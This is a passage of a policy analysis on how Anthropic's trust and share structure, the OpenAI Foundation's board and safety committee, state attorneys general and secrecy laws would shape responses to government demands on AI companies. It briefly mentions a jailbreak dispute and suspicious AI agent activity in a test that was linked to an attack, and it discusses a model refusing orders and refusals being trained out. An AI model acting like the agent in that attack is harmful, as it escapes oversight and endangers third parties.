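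Google staff's 2018 petition against Project Maven had been more successful, but Google could wait for that contract to end. In 2026 the companies had just seen the government cut off a competitor for refusing, and only hours passed between Anthropic's deadline and OpenAI's announcement. Staff protests probably work best when the company has time to reconsider and can do without the customer.

### Can the model itself refuse?

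In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses to shape the model's values and behavior. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even Anthropic, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. This could matter if AI systems take over the work of the engineers whose refusal can now delay a bad order. But Claude may not be able to tell whether an order is legitimate, especially if someone lies to it or splits the job into harmless-looking pieces. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, so a specialized version for an agency could follow different rules. Most importantly, Anthropic can retrain Claude, and the constitution tells the model not to undermine legitimate efforts to retrain it. A government that can make Anthropic's leaders comply can therefore have the refusal trained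 out, though this would take time and willing staff.

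## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

If Anthropic's leaders complied with a demand they should have refused, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could change who sits on the board, but it can't answer a government demand itself. The trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Nearly all of their influence comes from their power to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

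Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. The company's founders expected to need billions of dollars from investors, but they didn't want investors to have the final say over a technology the founders considered dangerous. In late 2023 the trust elected one of the five directors, and Anthropic planned for it to elect three eventually, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The rules changed again in 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), came out on October 26, and trading began on November 19.

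### The five share classes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes each class, and the newsletter thezvi explains who gets the more unusual ones.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders vote on | A share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | Most stockholder matters, at one vote per share | Yes |
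| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven founders | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1 percent of the total vote | No |
| T (a single share) | The trust | Electing and removing the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | Almost nothing | Yes |

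The seven founders own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Founder LLC's share gives them 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Each founder's own Class A shares carry about another 1.6 percent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the founders have about 61 percent of the vote.

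Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't use this power alone. Any four of the seven founders can direct Founder LLC's share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders deadlock, the LLC votes in proportion to everyone else's shares, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Four of Amodei's co-founders could therefore outvote him, whereas nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. But the seven have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and one is Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

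The founders added their special share late. The first confidential draft of the prospectus left control of the board with the trust and didn't include the share, according to the lawyer who compared seven drafts for The Legal 500. The share has no expiry date but will disappear once enough founders have left.

### Counting votes on the board

The board has seven seats. The trust elects three directors, and the other stockholders elect three. Since the founders hold most of the other stockholders' votes, they can fill all three of those seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

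Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies are exempt if one holder or group controls their board elections, and that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. On the day of the listing, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the trust elects four of the seven directors. That number is correct, but the trust needs the committee's cooperation to fill one of the four seats.

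The trust seems to have had a stronger position before the listing. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted four board seats for the trust to fill and described no committee that could object. Three belonged to Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and the fourth was empty. The other directors were Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred stockholders had elected.

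Suppose Dario Amodei agrees to the Monday letter and the trust's three directors object. If the three directors elected by the stockholders support him, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is three to three. Under the October charter the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would win, assuming the listing didn't change that rule. The nominating committee could also keep the seat empty by rejecting the trust's nominees. The founders therefore have less reason than the trustees to compromise on a candidate.

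### Can the trustees change a decision by Friday?

The trustees can't dismiss Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A company spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust couldn't remove him or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. According to NDTV Profit, the trust's powers in the 2026 prospectus don't include dismissing him either.

The trustees can't direct the board's decisions either. The directors they elect owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must also weigh its stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. A trustee can try to persuade a director, but the director is free to disagree.

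A trustee who wants to reverse Amodei's answer must therefore take several steps. The times in the table are rough guesses, because there is no public record of the trust trying this.

| Step | Likely time | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A trustee learns of the demand | Hours, or never | Secrecy rules, or executives who don't mention it |
| The trustees meet and agree to object | One or two days | Disagreement, or too little technical information |
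| They persuade their directors to raise it with the board | One or two days | Directors who think Amodei is right |
| They replace directors who won't raise it | Weeks or months | A shortage of good candidates |
| The board meets and overrules Amodei | A few days | No fourth vote |

The trustees may never learn of a government demand. Anthropic's 2023 design entitled the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company, but another government contract might not count as one.

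The trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so the trustees could probably remove a director by written consent on the day they agreed to do so, unless the charter forbids written consents. Finding a successor usually takes longer. The trust still had an empty seat in October, about six weeks before the largest initial public offering on record.

Even with three directors on its side, the trust would also need a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the effort of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority."

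The listing did give the trustees one new source of leverage. A listed company generally has to report a director's departure within four business days, so removing a director would alert the public that something might be wrong, even if secrecy rules hid the reason.

By Friday, the trustees could realistically do little more than call the directors they chose. Their main influence comes much earlier, in choosing directors who would ask to see such a letter and be willing to vote against the chief executive.

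People close to Anthropic have disagreed about what the trust's directors could do. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. Hadfield seems right about the formal powers, since four directors on a full board can dismiss a chief executive. The new rule for the seventh seat makes the trust's three directors less likely to find a fourth vote. If they did find one, the founders couldn't simply vote those three off the board, as Zuckerberg could at Meta.

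### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them?

Anthropic chose the first trustees. The trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the company, so they can decline to re-elect a colleague.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington defense think tank, joined in 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, joined in January 2026. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of them is a technical AI safety researcher, and thezvi describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." In a dispute like the one in June over how dangerous a jailbreak was, the four would have to rely on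 other people's judgment.

The founders can't remove the trust by an ordinary stockholder vote. Delaware law generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter change that would harm its special rights. The October charter also required the trust's consent before anyone could convert its Class T share into ordinary stock, as loops notes. Anthropic has planned for the share being eliminated or passing to someone else, and directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to The Standard.

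The trustees are also governed by a separate trust agreement, which was not public in October. loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the agreement.

### Is the trust powerless?

Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't give the threshold. Some long-standing stockholders also had a right to enforce the trust agreement, so outsiders wondered whether those stockholders could use it to restrain the trustees.

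In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that nobody outside the company could tell whether the trust would survive a serious conflict with stockholders. If a few large investors could gather enough votes, they could remove the trustees' power once the trustees used it.

The prospectus confirms that others can overrule the trust. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can do so together, with employees voting through their Class E shares. The number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity, and Class E disappears when the founders' special share does.

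The prospectus is more reassuring about outside investors. Amazon and Google each have a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their Class N shares carry almost no votes, which is a fairly good answer to the fear that Amazon would take over the trust. Public stockholders can't outvote the founders. There is more reason to worry about the founders than in 2024, because they now have a voting bloc that doesn't shrink when they sell stock.

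How easily the founders could overrule the trust depends on how many employees' votes they need. Amodei is the employees' boss, and he might easily swing a close vote by telling them that the trustees were about to wreck the company. A large supermajority would be much harder to get if many employees thought the trustees were right. The founders would have to explain themselves to many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees either way, so they couldn't overrule the trust in secret or, probably, by Friday. But the trustees know the founders have this option, and they may avoid a fight they expect to lose.

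The trust has at least used its main power, appointing Hastings to the board in May 2025. Shah explained the choice in Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The appointment is weak evidence of independence, because Daniela Amodei welcomed Hastings as an "ideal addition." Stronger evidence would be the trust appointing a director over the founders' objections, but there is no public example of that.

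### The trust's role in safety decisions

The trustees have one power that doesn't depend on the directors. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, they can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers of rivals' models.

This power to block is narrow, because the Monday letter might never lead to a Risk Report. The trustees also can't veto changes to the policy itself, since the board has to consult them but can ignore their advice.

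The board's safety and risk committee could be more useful in an emergency. Its members are Liddell and Narasimhan, according to The Standard, and the trust elected both. The board could let these two directors decide how to answer government demands, but officials would then have only two people to persuade, and Liddell has worked for Trump. There is no public sign that the board has given them this authority. Without it, the committee would have to take its objections to the full board, where the trust's directors have only three certain votes.

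### Would the trust stop the founders?

The trustees' main advantage over the founders is that they don't profit from Anthropic's decisions. Each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have committed to donate 80 percent of their wealth, but that would still leave each with about $4 billion from these shares. When the government wanted Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, the founders, unlike the trustees, stood to lose money by agreeing.

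The directors whom the trustees choose are less financially detached. Hastings holds 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offering price. Financial Express reports that a charitable fund he established was interested in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering, and it also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Liddell. These interests give both men some reason to dislike a decision that would sink the share price, though they may not affect Hastings's vote, because he is a billionaire and wouldn't personally own the fund's shares.

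The trust probably offers decent protection against one corrupt founder. If Amodei secretly traded a model for a political favor and the board found out, the trust's three directors would need only one more vote to dismiss him. The other founders would have good reason to help, since the scandal could destroy the company they built. Four of them could also use Founder LLC's share to replace the directors who supported him.

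The Trust offers much less protection if the founders agree with one another. They would have three directors, considerable influence over the seventh seat and perhaps enough support among employees to overrule the trustees. The trustees could embarrass the founders by removing a director or resigning, but probably couldn't stop them.

The same would be true if the founders refused a demand that Anthropic ought to accept. If a government had good evidence that a model was dangerous and the founders wanted to keep selling it, the trust's three directors could argue for withdrawing it but would still be one vote short.

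### Would the trust resist the government?

Officials would gain little by threatening the trustees over the Monday letter, because the trustees can't commit the company to anything. To change Anthropic's answer through the trust, officials would have to win over most of the trustees, wait for them to install new directors, and still find a fourth vote on the board. The founders' power is helpful here, although it is a problem when they are corrupt.

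Pressuring investors wouldn't work much better. In June Amazon's chief executive described the Fable jailbreak to White House officials, but Amazon's shares don't give it the votes to replace Anthropic's directors. However, Amazon also supplies much of Anthropic's computing power, which could matter more than votes.

The trustees and directors are easier to pressure through their other jobs. Jason Matheny, one of the first trustees, ran RAND, a research organization that does a lot of work for the US government. He left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a job at the government's AI Safety Institute. Today, an official could make Fontaine's or Narasimhan's main job harder without mentioning Anthropic, because Fontaine's think tank works closely with defense officials and Narasimhan's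 company needs federal regulators to approve its drugs.

The same ties could also help Anthropic refuse. A former White House official may recognize an improper request sooner than a technology executive would, and may know whom to call to find out whether the president really wants it. Fontaine could probably tell the board whether other suppliers had received similar demands. But people with this background may give officials the benefit of the doubt on national security, especially if they hope to return to government. The February refusal doesn't show which effect is stronger, because no account of it describes what the trustees did.

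On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to make its models safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure," Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. For now, whether Anthropic keeps that promise depends mostly on him and the other founders.

That will change when most of them have left and their special share disappears. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which companies have often used to slow hostile takeovers. This could also slow officials who want a friendlier board. But the trust will then have much more control over the company, so officials will have far more reason to pressure its five trustees.

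## What can the OpenAI Foundation do?

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, chooses all the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation also has a committee that can stop the release of a model without needing the consent of Sam Altman, the chief executive. On paper, these powers are much stronger than those of Anthropic's trust, which chooses some of that company's directors, but nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on OpenAI Group's board.

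OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later ran a commercial subsidiary. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit to do charity work. It settled on a compromise under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were reviewing the plan, and completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

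A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the Foundation's main powers. The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or create new stock with the right to vote on directors.

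Other stockholders can remove directors too, but they can't choose the replacements. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote and that the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to OpenAI's own figures and Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). If the Foundation opposed a removal, the others would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares, so they couldn't succeed without Microsoft.

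So the Foundation has more complete power to replace directors than Anthropic's trust does. The Foundation's board could in principle remove all the other OpenAI Group directors in an afternoon and appoint people who would dismiss Altman.

In practice, the Foundation's directors would be removing themselves. Until September 2026, all of them except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Altman sits on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. If OpenAI Group's directors approved Altman's decision to comply with the Monday letter, nearly the same people would have to decide, as the Foundation's board, that they had been wrong. If they had disliked his decision, they could have overruled him as OpenAI Group's directors without involving the Foundation.

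The directors have different legal duties in their two roles. As Foundation directors, they must serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. As OpenAI Group directors, they can usually weigh stockholders' interests as well, but on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's, whose directors must always give some weight to stockholders' financial interests. An OpenAI director couldn't properly justify handing over a dangerous model by citing the contract's value. The director could still argue that helping a democratic government serves humanity, and a court might well accept that.

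Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the Foundation's shares at close to $200 billion in September. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If OpenAI lost its government customers over a refusal, the Foundation would have less to spend on curing diseases, and its directors might sincerely believe that this harms the mission.

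The California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He attends OpenAI Group's board meetings but can't vote. His appointment seems to satisfy the condition, though he and Kolter still can't outvote the directors who serve on both boards.

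A stock-market listing could change some of this. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI said on June 8 it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus and had not decided on timing. In October, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* that OpenAI planned to list in 2027. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders can't check how it would affect the Foundation's powers. The Foundation would have to consent to losing its right to appoint directors, and give California's attorney general 21 days' notice first.

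### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Kolter chairs it, and Christiano joined in September. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in 2024 but left in September of that year, when OpenAI made it independent of management. The members besides Kolter were then Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

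The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee therefore doesn't need Altman's agreement, whereas he can overrule the staff's Safety Advisory Group.

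Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This partly answers Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter's testimony would be stronger evidence if Altman had opposed a delay and been overruled. The lack of pushback could mean that Altman respects the committee, or that it has never asked for anything he strongly opposed.

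The committee's biggest problem is probably a lack of information. Kolter can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors receive. If Altman doesn't tell the directors about the Monday letter, Kolter won't hear about it either. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

The Hugging Face attack in July shows how much a committee in this position could miss. On June 27, about two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious agent activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required." It isn't public whether anyone told the committee. A quiet arrangement with a government agency would involve fewer people than that test did, and they would have more reason to hide it.

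The committee also depends on the rest of the Foundation's board, which can presumably change the committee's membership by majority vote. The California memorandum doesn't stop the board from reducing the committee's authority, as long as the board warns the attorney general first. If Kolter and Christiano blocked something the other directors badly wanted, those directors might be able to undo the block.

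### Does the committee's authority cover a government contract?

The committee oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment." OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 board resolution that defines this authority, or the contract that grants the approval right. As of September, OpenAI also hadn't disclosed whether the committee reviewed the company's February agreement with the Pentagon. The table is therefore only a reading of the memorandum's wording.

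| What the government wants | Could the committee stop OpenAI from agreeing? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the best model without safeguards | Probably, because this is a deployment and safeguards are plainly a safety matter |
| A model retrained to stop refusing | Probably, because this is model development |
| An existing model for "all lawful uses" | Unclear |
| A customer's conversations | Probably not |
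| The withdrawal of a model | No, because it can halt a release but has no stated power to order one |

The third row matters most, because it describes what the Pentagon asked for in 2026. The committee could argue that putting a model on a classified network is a deployment, and that contract limits on surveillance and weapons are safety measures. OpenAI's executives could reply that the model's safeguards haven't changed and that what a lawful customer may do with it is a policy question. Both readings seem reasonable, so directors who wanted to avoid a dispute with the Pentagon would have an easy excuse to choose the executives' narrower reading.

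The committee's authority would have been more useful in a dispute like Anthropic's in June, when Dario Amodei was judging the danger of a model he had a financial reason to keep selling. At OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano could have read the evidence and stopped the release over Altman's objection. They also know far more about AI than Anthropic's trustees do. But the committee's authority also means that officials can call Kolter when the chief executive refuses, whether their reason is good or bad.

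Christiano's other job complicates this because he is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive against Anthropic. He has recused himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, but his superiors could still be annoyed by how he votes on the committee. Still, he has shown some independence. When he joined, Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

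### Altman's dismissal and return in 2023

The nonprofit's board tried to replace OpenAI's chief executive once, under the old structure. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as the board's chairman. Brockman wasn't at the meeting, and he quit the same day.

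The board plainly had the legal power to do this, but *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how quickly the decision collapsed. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including even Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone.

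OpenAI announced Altman's return late on Tuesday. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

The directors could fire Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If they had held out, the nonprofit might have controlled a company with few employees while Altman rebuilt its models with Microsoft's money and computers. Many employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

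The directors gave only a vague reason for dismissing Altman, and Brockman said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was the only manager who knew about it in advance. They might have avoided part of the failure if they had explained what Altman had done and reached an understanding with Microsoft first. The episode suggests that a nonprofit board needs some of the staff, and whoever supplies the computing power, to stay when it removes a popular chief executive, but it doesn't prove that such a removal can never succeed.

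It is much weaker evidence about government demands, because no government had asked OpenAI for anything. If the directors had dismissed Altman for secretly helping an agency spy on Americans, many of those 670 employees might have taken the board's side. In February 2026, about 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter against the use of AI for that kind of spying. Microsoft's reaction would be harder to predict, because the company also sells to the US government.

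The employees' loyalty could also help a chief executive resist the state. If Altman refused the Monday letter and officials frightened the Foundation's directors into replacing him, the employees could threaten to leave again, and his successor might have nobody to build the version the agency wanted. But in 2023 a rich company was ready to hire all of them within days. A company that depended on federal contracts might not make that offer to people who had just defied the government.

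### The attorneys general of Delaware and California

Two state attorneys general can sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its mission, though the public can't. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state. If the Foundation's directors let OpenAI hand over a dangerous model because the contract was lucrative, either attorney general could in principle sue them for breaching their duties. Bonta can also enforce the memorandum in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI can't end it without his consent.

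Neither attorney general would necessarily hear about the Monday letter in time, and they might learn of it months later or never. OpenAI Group's senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The 21-day notice rule covers changes such as a sale of the company, a new mission or a move of its headquarters out of California, but not government contracts.

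They could still influence the answer by deterring the directors from agreeing. A director under pressure from a federal official could reply that agreeing might get him sued in Delaware. That reply is useful when the official is only making a request, but it wouldn't help against a valid federal order, because federal law overrides state law.

The president can't dismiss Jennings or Bonta, who answer to their own states' voters. Both are Democrats, so they had little political reason to help the Trump administration pressure an AI company in 2026. Their successors may be friendlier to whoever is president.

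The attorneys general also make government demands, and the Foundation has its current powers because of one such demand. OpenAI gave up its original plan because Jennings and Bonta could have sued to stop it. That was pressure, but the demand looks legitimate because they had legal authority over charities, they were protecting a charitable purpose, and OpenAI could have defended itself before a judge.

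An attorney general could also abuse this leverage. Bonta reserved all his rights when he agreed not to object, and his agreement depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. A successor who wanted ChatGPT to stop giving unflattering answers about him could threaten to reopen the restructuring shortly before OpenAI sold shares to the public. He wouldn't need to win in court to cause an expensive delay. There is no public sign that either attorney general's office has done anything like this.

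### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, argue that arrangements like OpenAI's tend to backfire. Gioino (2026) summarizes their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and interviews Fried in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a board of independent directors could overrule it to protect the ice cream maker's social mission. These directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't easily remove them. In 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Customers boycotted Unilever's products, and several states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the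 ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. They sued, but a federal judge refused to block the deal. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made the same mistake in 2023. The directors wanted a safer company, but Altman stayed in charge, most of them left the board, and several safety-minded researchers quit. Fried thinks the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained today. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of its investors could abolish the trust. He calls this a kill switch and expects it to make the trustees careful.

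The pattern is real, but it rests on only three companies, and Anthropic's trust hasn't faced a serious conflict. It's also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI might have lost the same researchers even if the board had never acted, since Anthropic's founders had already left over similar concerns in 2020. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value after the 2021 announcement, but the ice cream dispute can't explain the whole loss. Unilever warned investors about rising costs the same week, and its shares fell again six months later when it tried to buy a large consumer-health business.

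The article also omits a check on the Foundation, which is that stockholders can remove up to a third of OpenAI Group's directors each year. Its description of Anthropic predates the prospectus, under which the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This power therefore no longer belongs mainly to outside investors. The founders and employees are best placed to use it, and they are also the people the trust might need to stop.

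Fried and Reiter treat Ben & Jerry's mainly as a warning about harm to investors, but it may be more useful as an example of government pressure. The independent directors refused to do some business on political grounds. State governments then punished Unilever, which could still make deals involving the brand, and Unilever reversed the refusal. The states never had to persuade or threaten the directors.

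OpenAI's structure is legally stronger than that, because the Foundation has no parent company that could bypass it. But officials could pressure Microsoft or another supplier of computing power, as the states pressured Unilever. Investors could also demand weaker powers for the Foundation before they buy shares in a public offering. If the structure lowers the price OpenAI can get for its shares, Fried wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. He notes that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

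## Who is allowed to know about a secret demand?

A director or trustee who doesn't know about a government demand can't refuse it. The chief executive might not mention it to them, and the government can also prohibit disclosure. It can classify the demand, so that only people it has approved may see it, or issue an order that itself requires the recipient to keep it secret.

### Who must be cleared for classified work

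A cleared person is someone the government has approved to receive classified information. The company needs its own approval and can't apply for it alone. A government agency or a company that already has clearance must sponsor it, according to the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*.

Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations then requires three officials to hold clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior management official, the security officer, and the official in charge of the insider-threat program. The senior management official, often the chief executive, is accountable for the facility and must stay fully informed about its classified work. This official appoints the other two and may give both jobs to one employee, so two people can fill all three posts.

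The three don't automatically include the directors or the general counsel. But the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* also covers anyone with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide" matters affecting the company's management or its classified contracts, which plainly includes directors. The government can require each of these people to get a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

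To exclude a director from classified information, the board passes a resolution and sends the government a copy. The resolution states that the director won't need or have access to the information and "does not occupy a position that would enable them to adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts.

That wording still lets an excluded director vote to refuse a demand. But if excluded directors voted to stop classified work already under way, officials could reply that the resolution had been false and question the company's clearance. Voting against a new contract seems safer, because the company isn't performing it yet.

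A clearance doesn't entitle a director to see everything either. The eCFR defines an authorized person as someone with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know." Part 117 ties that need to work essential to a classified contract or program, which doesn't obviously include deciding whether the company should take part. Whoever lawfully holds the information usually judges who else needs it, so a chief executive could keep it from a cleared director by deciding that the director doesn't need to know.

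Trustees and nonprofit parents have even less access to the information. Anthropic's trustees elect directors, so the government could treat them as having indirect authority over the company and ask for their exclusion. Another federal rule, reproduced on the regulations site CustomsMobile, lets the government exclude a whole parent organization if its subsidiary does all the classified work.

If the government treated the OpenAI Foundation as such a parent, the exclusion would make little difference to directors who also sit on OpenAI Group's board, because they could get clearances there. It would matter much more for Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who vote only on the Foundation's board and are the two directors best qualified to judge whether a model is dangerous. Whether the government has excluded the Foundation isn't public.

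### Orders that carry their own secrecy

The FBI can restrict who knows about a national security letter without relying on security clearances. Under section 2709 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, it can forbid a company to disclose the letter if it certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company may still tell the people it needs in order to comply, a lawyer who is advising it, and anyone else the FBI director permits, but they must keep the secret too.

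An engineer who retrieves the records can clearly be told about the FBI's letter, and so can the general counsel. It's less clear whether a director can. The company could argue that its board is part of the company, or that it can't comply properly until the board has decided whether to contest the letter. The FBI could answer that the company can look up a customer's account without involving its directors. A cautious lawyer would ask the FBI for permission before telling the board.

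The company can also ask a judge to lift the secrecy. But the judge must keep it in place if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the listed harms, and that standard is easy to meet. Someone who knowingly breaks the secrecy to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

Surveillance directives under section 1881a of Title 50 are harder to discuss inside a company. A directive requires the company to keep the surveillance secret while assisting with it, and to store its records under security procedures that the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence approve. Section 1881a does not list who may be told, as the law on national security letters does. The company's lawyers must be able to see a directive, since the company has a right to challenge it in court. A company director would also need a clearance if the directive is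 classified, as it usually is.

This law lapsed in June 2026, but that probably didn't loosen the secrecy, since existing directives stayed in force. According to Banner and Backbone, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, later testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection. Once the directives expire, the government would need individual court orders, which also require companies to keep the surveillance secret. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) reports that these orders come from an older part of the surveillance act, which the lapse didn't affect.

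### Apple's notice in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a technical capability notice, which can require it to maintain the ability to hand over customers' data. The company may not reveal the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission.

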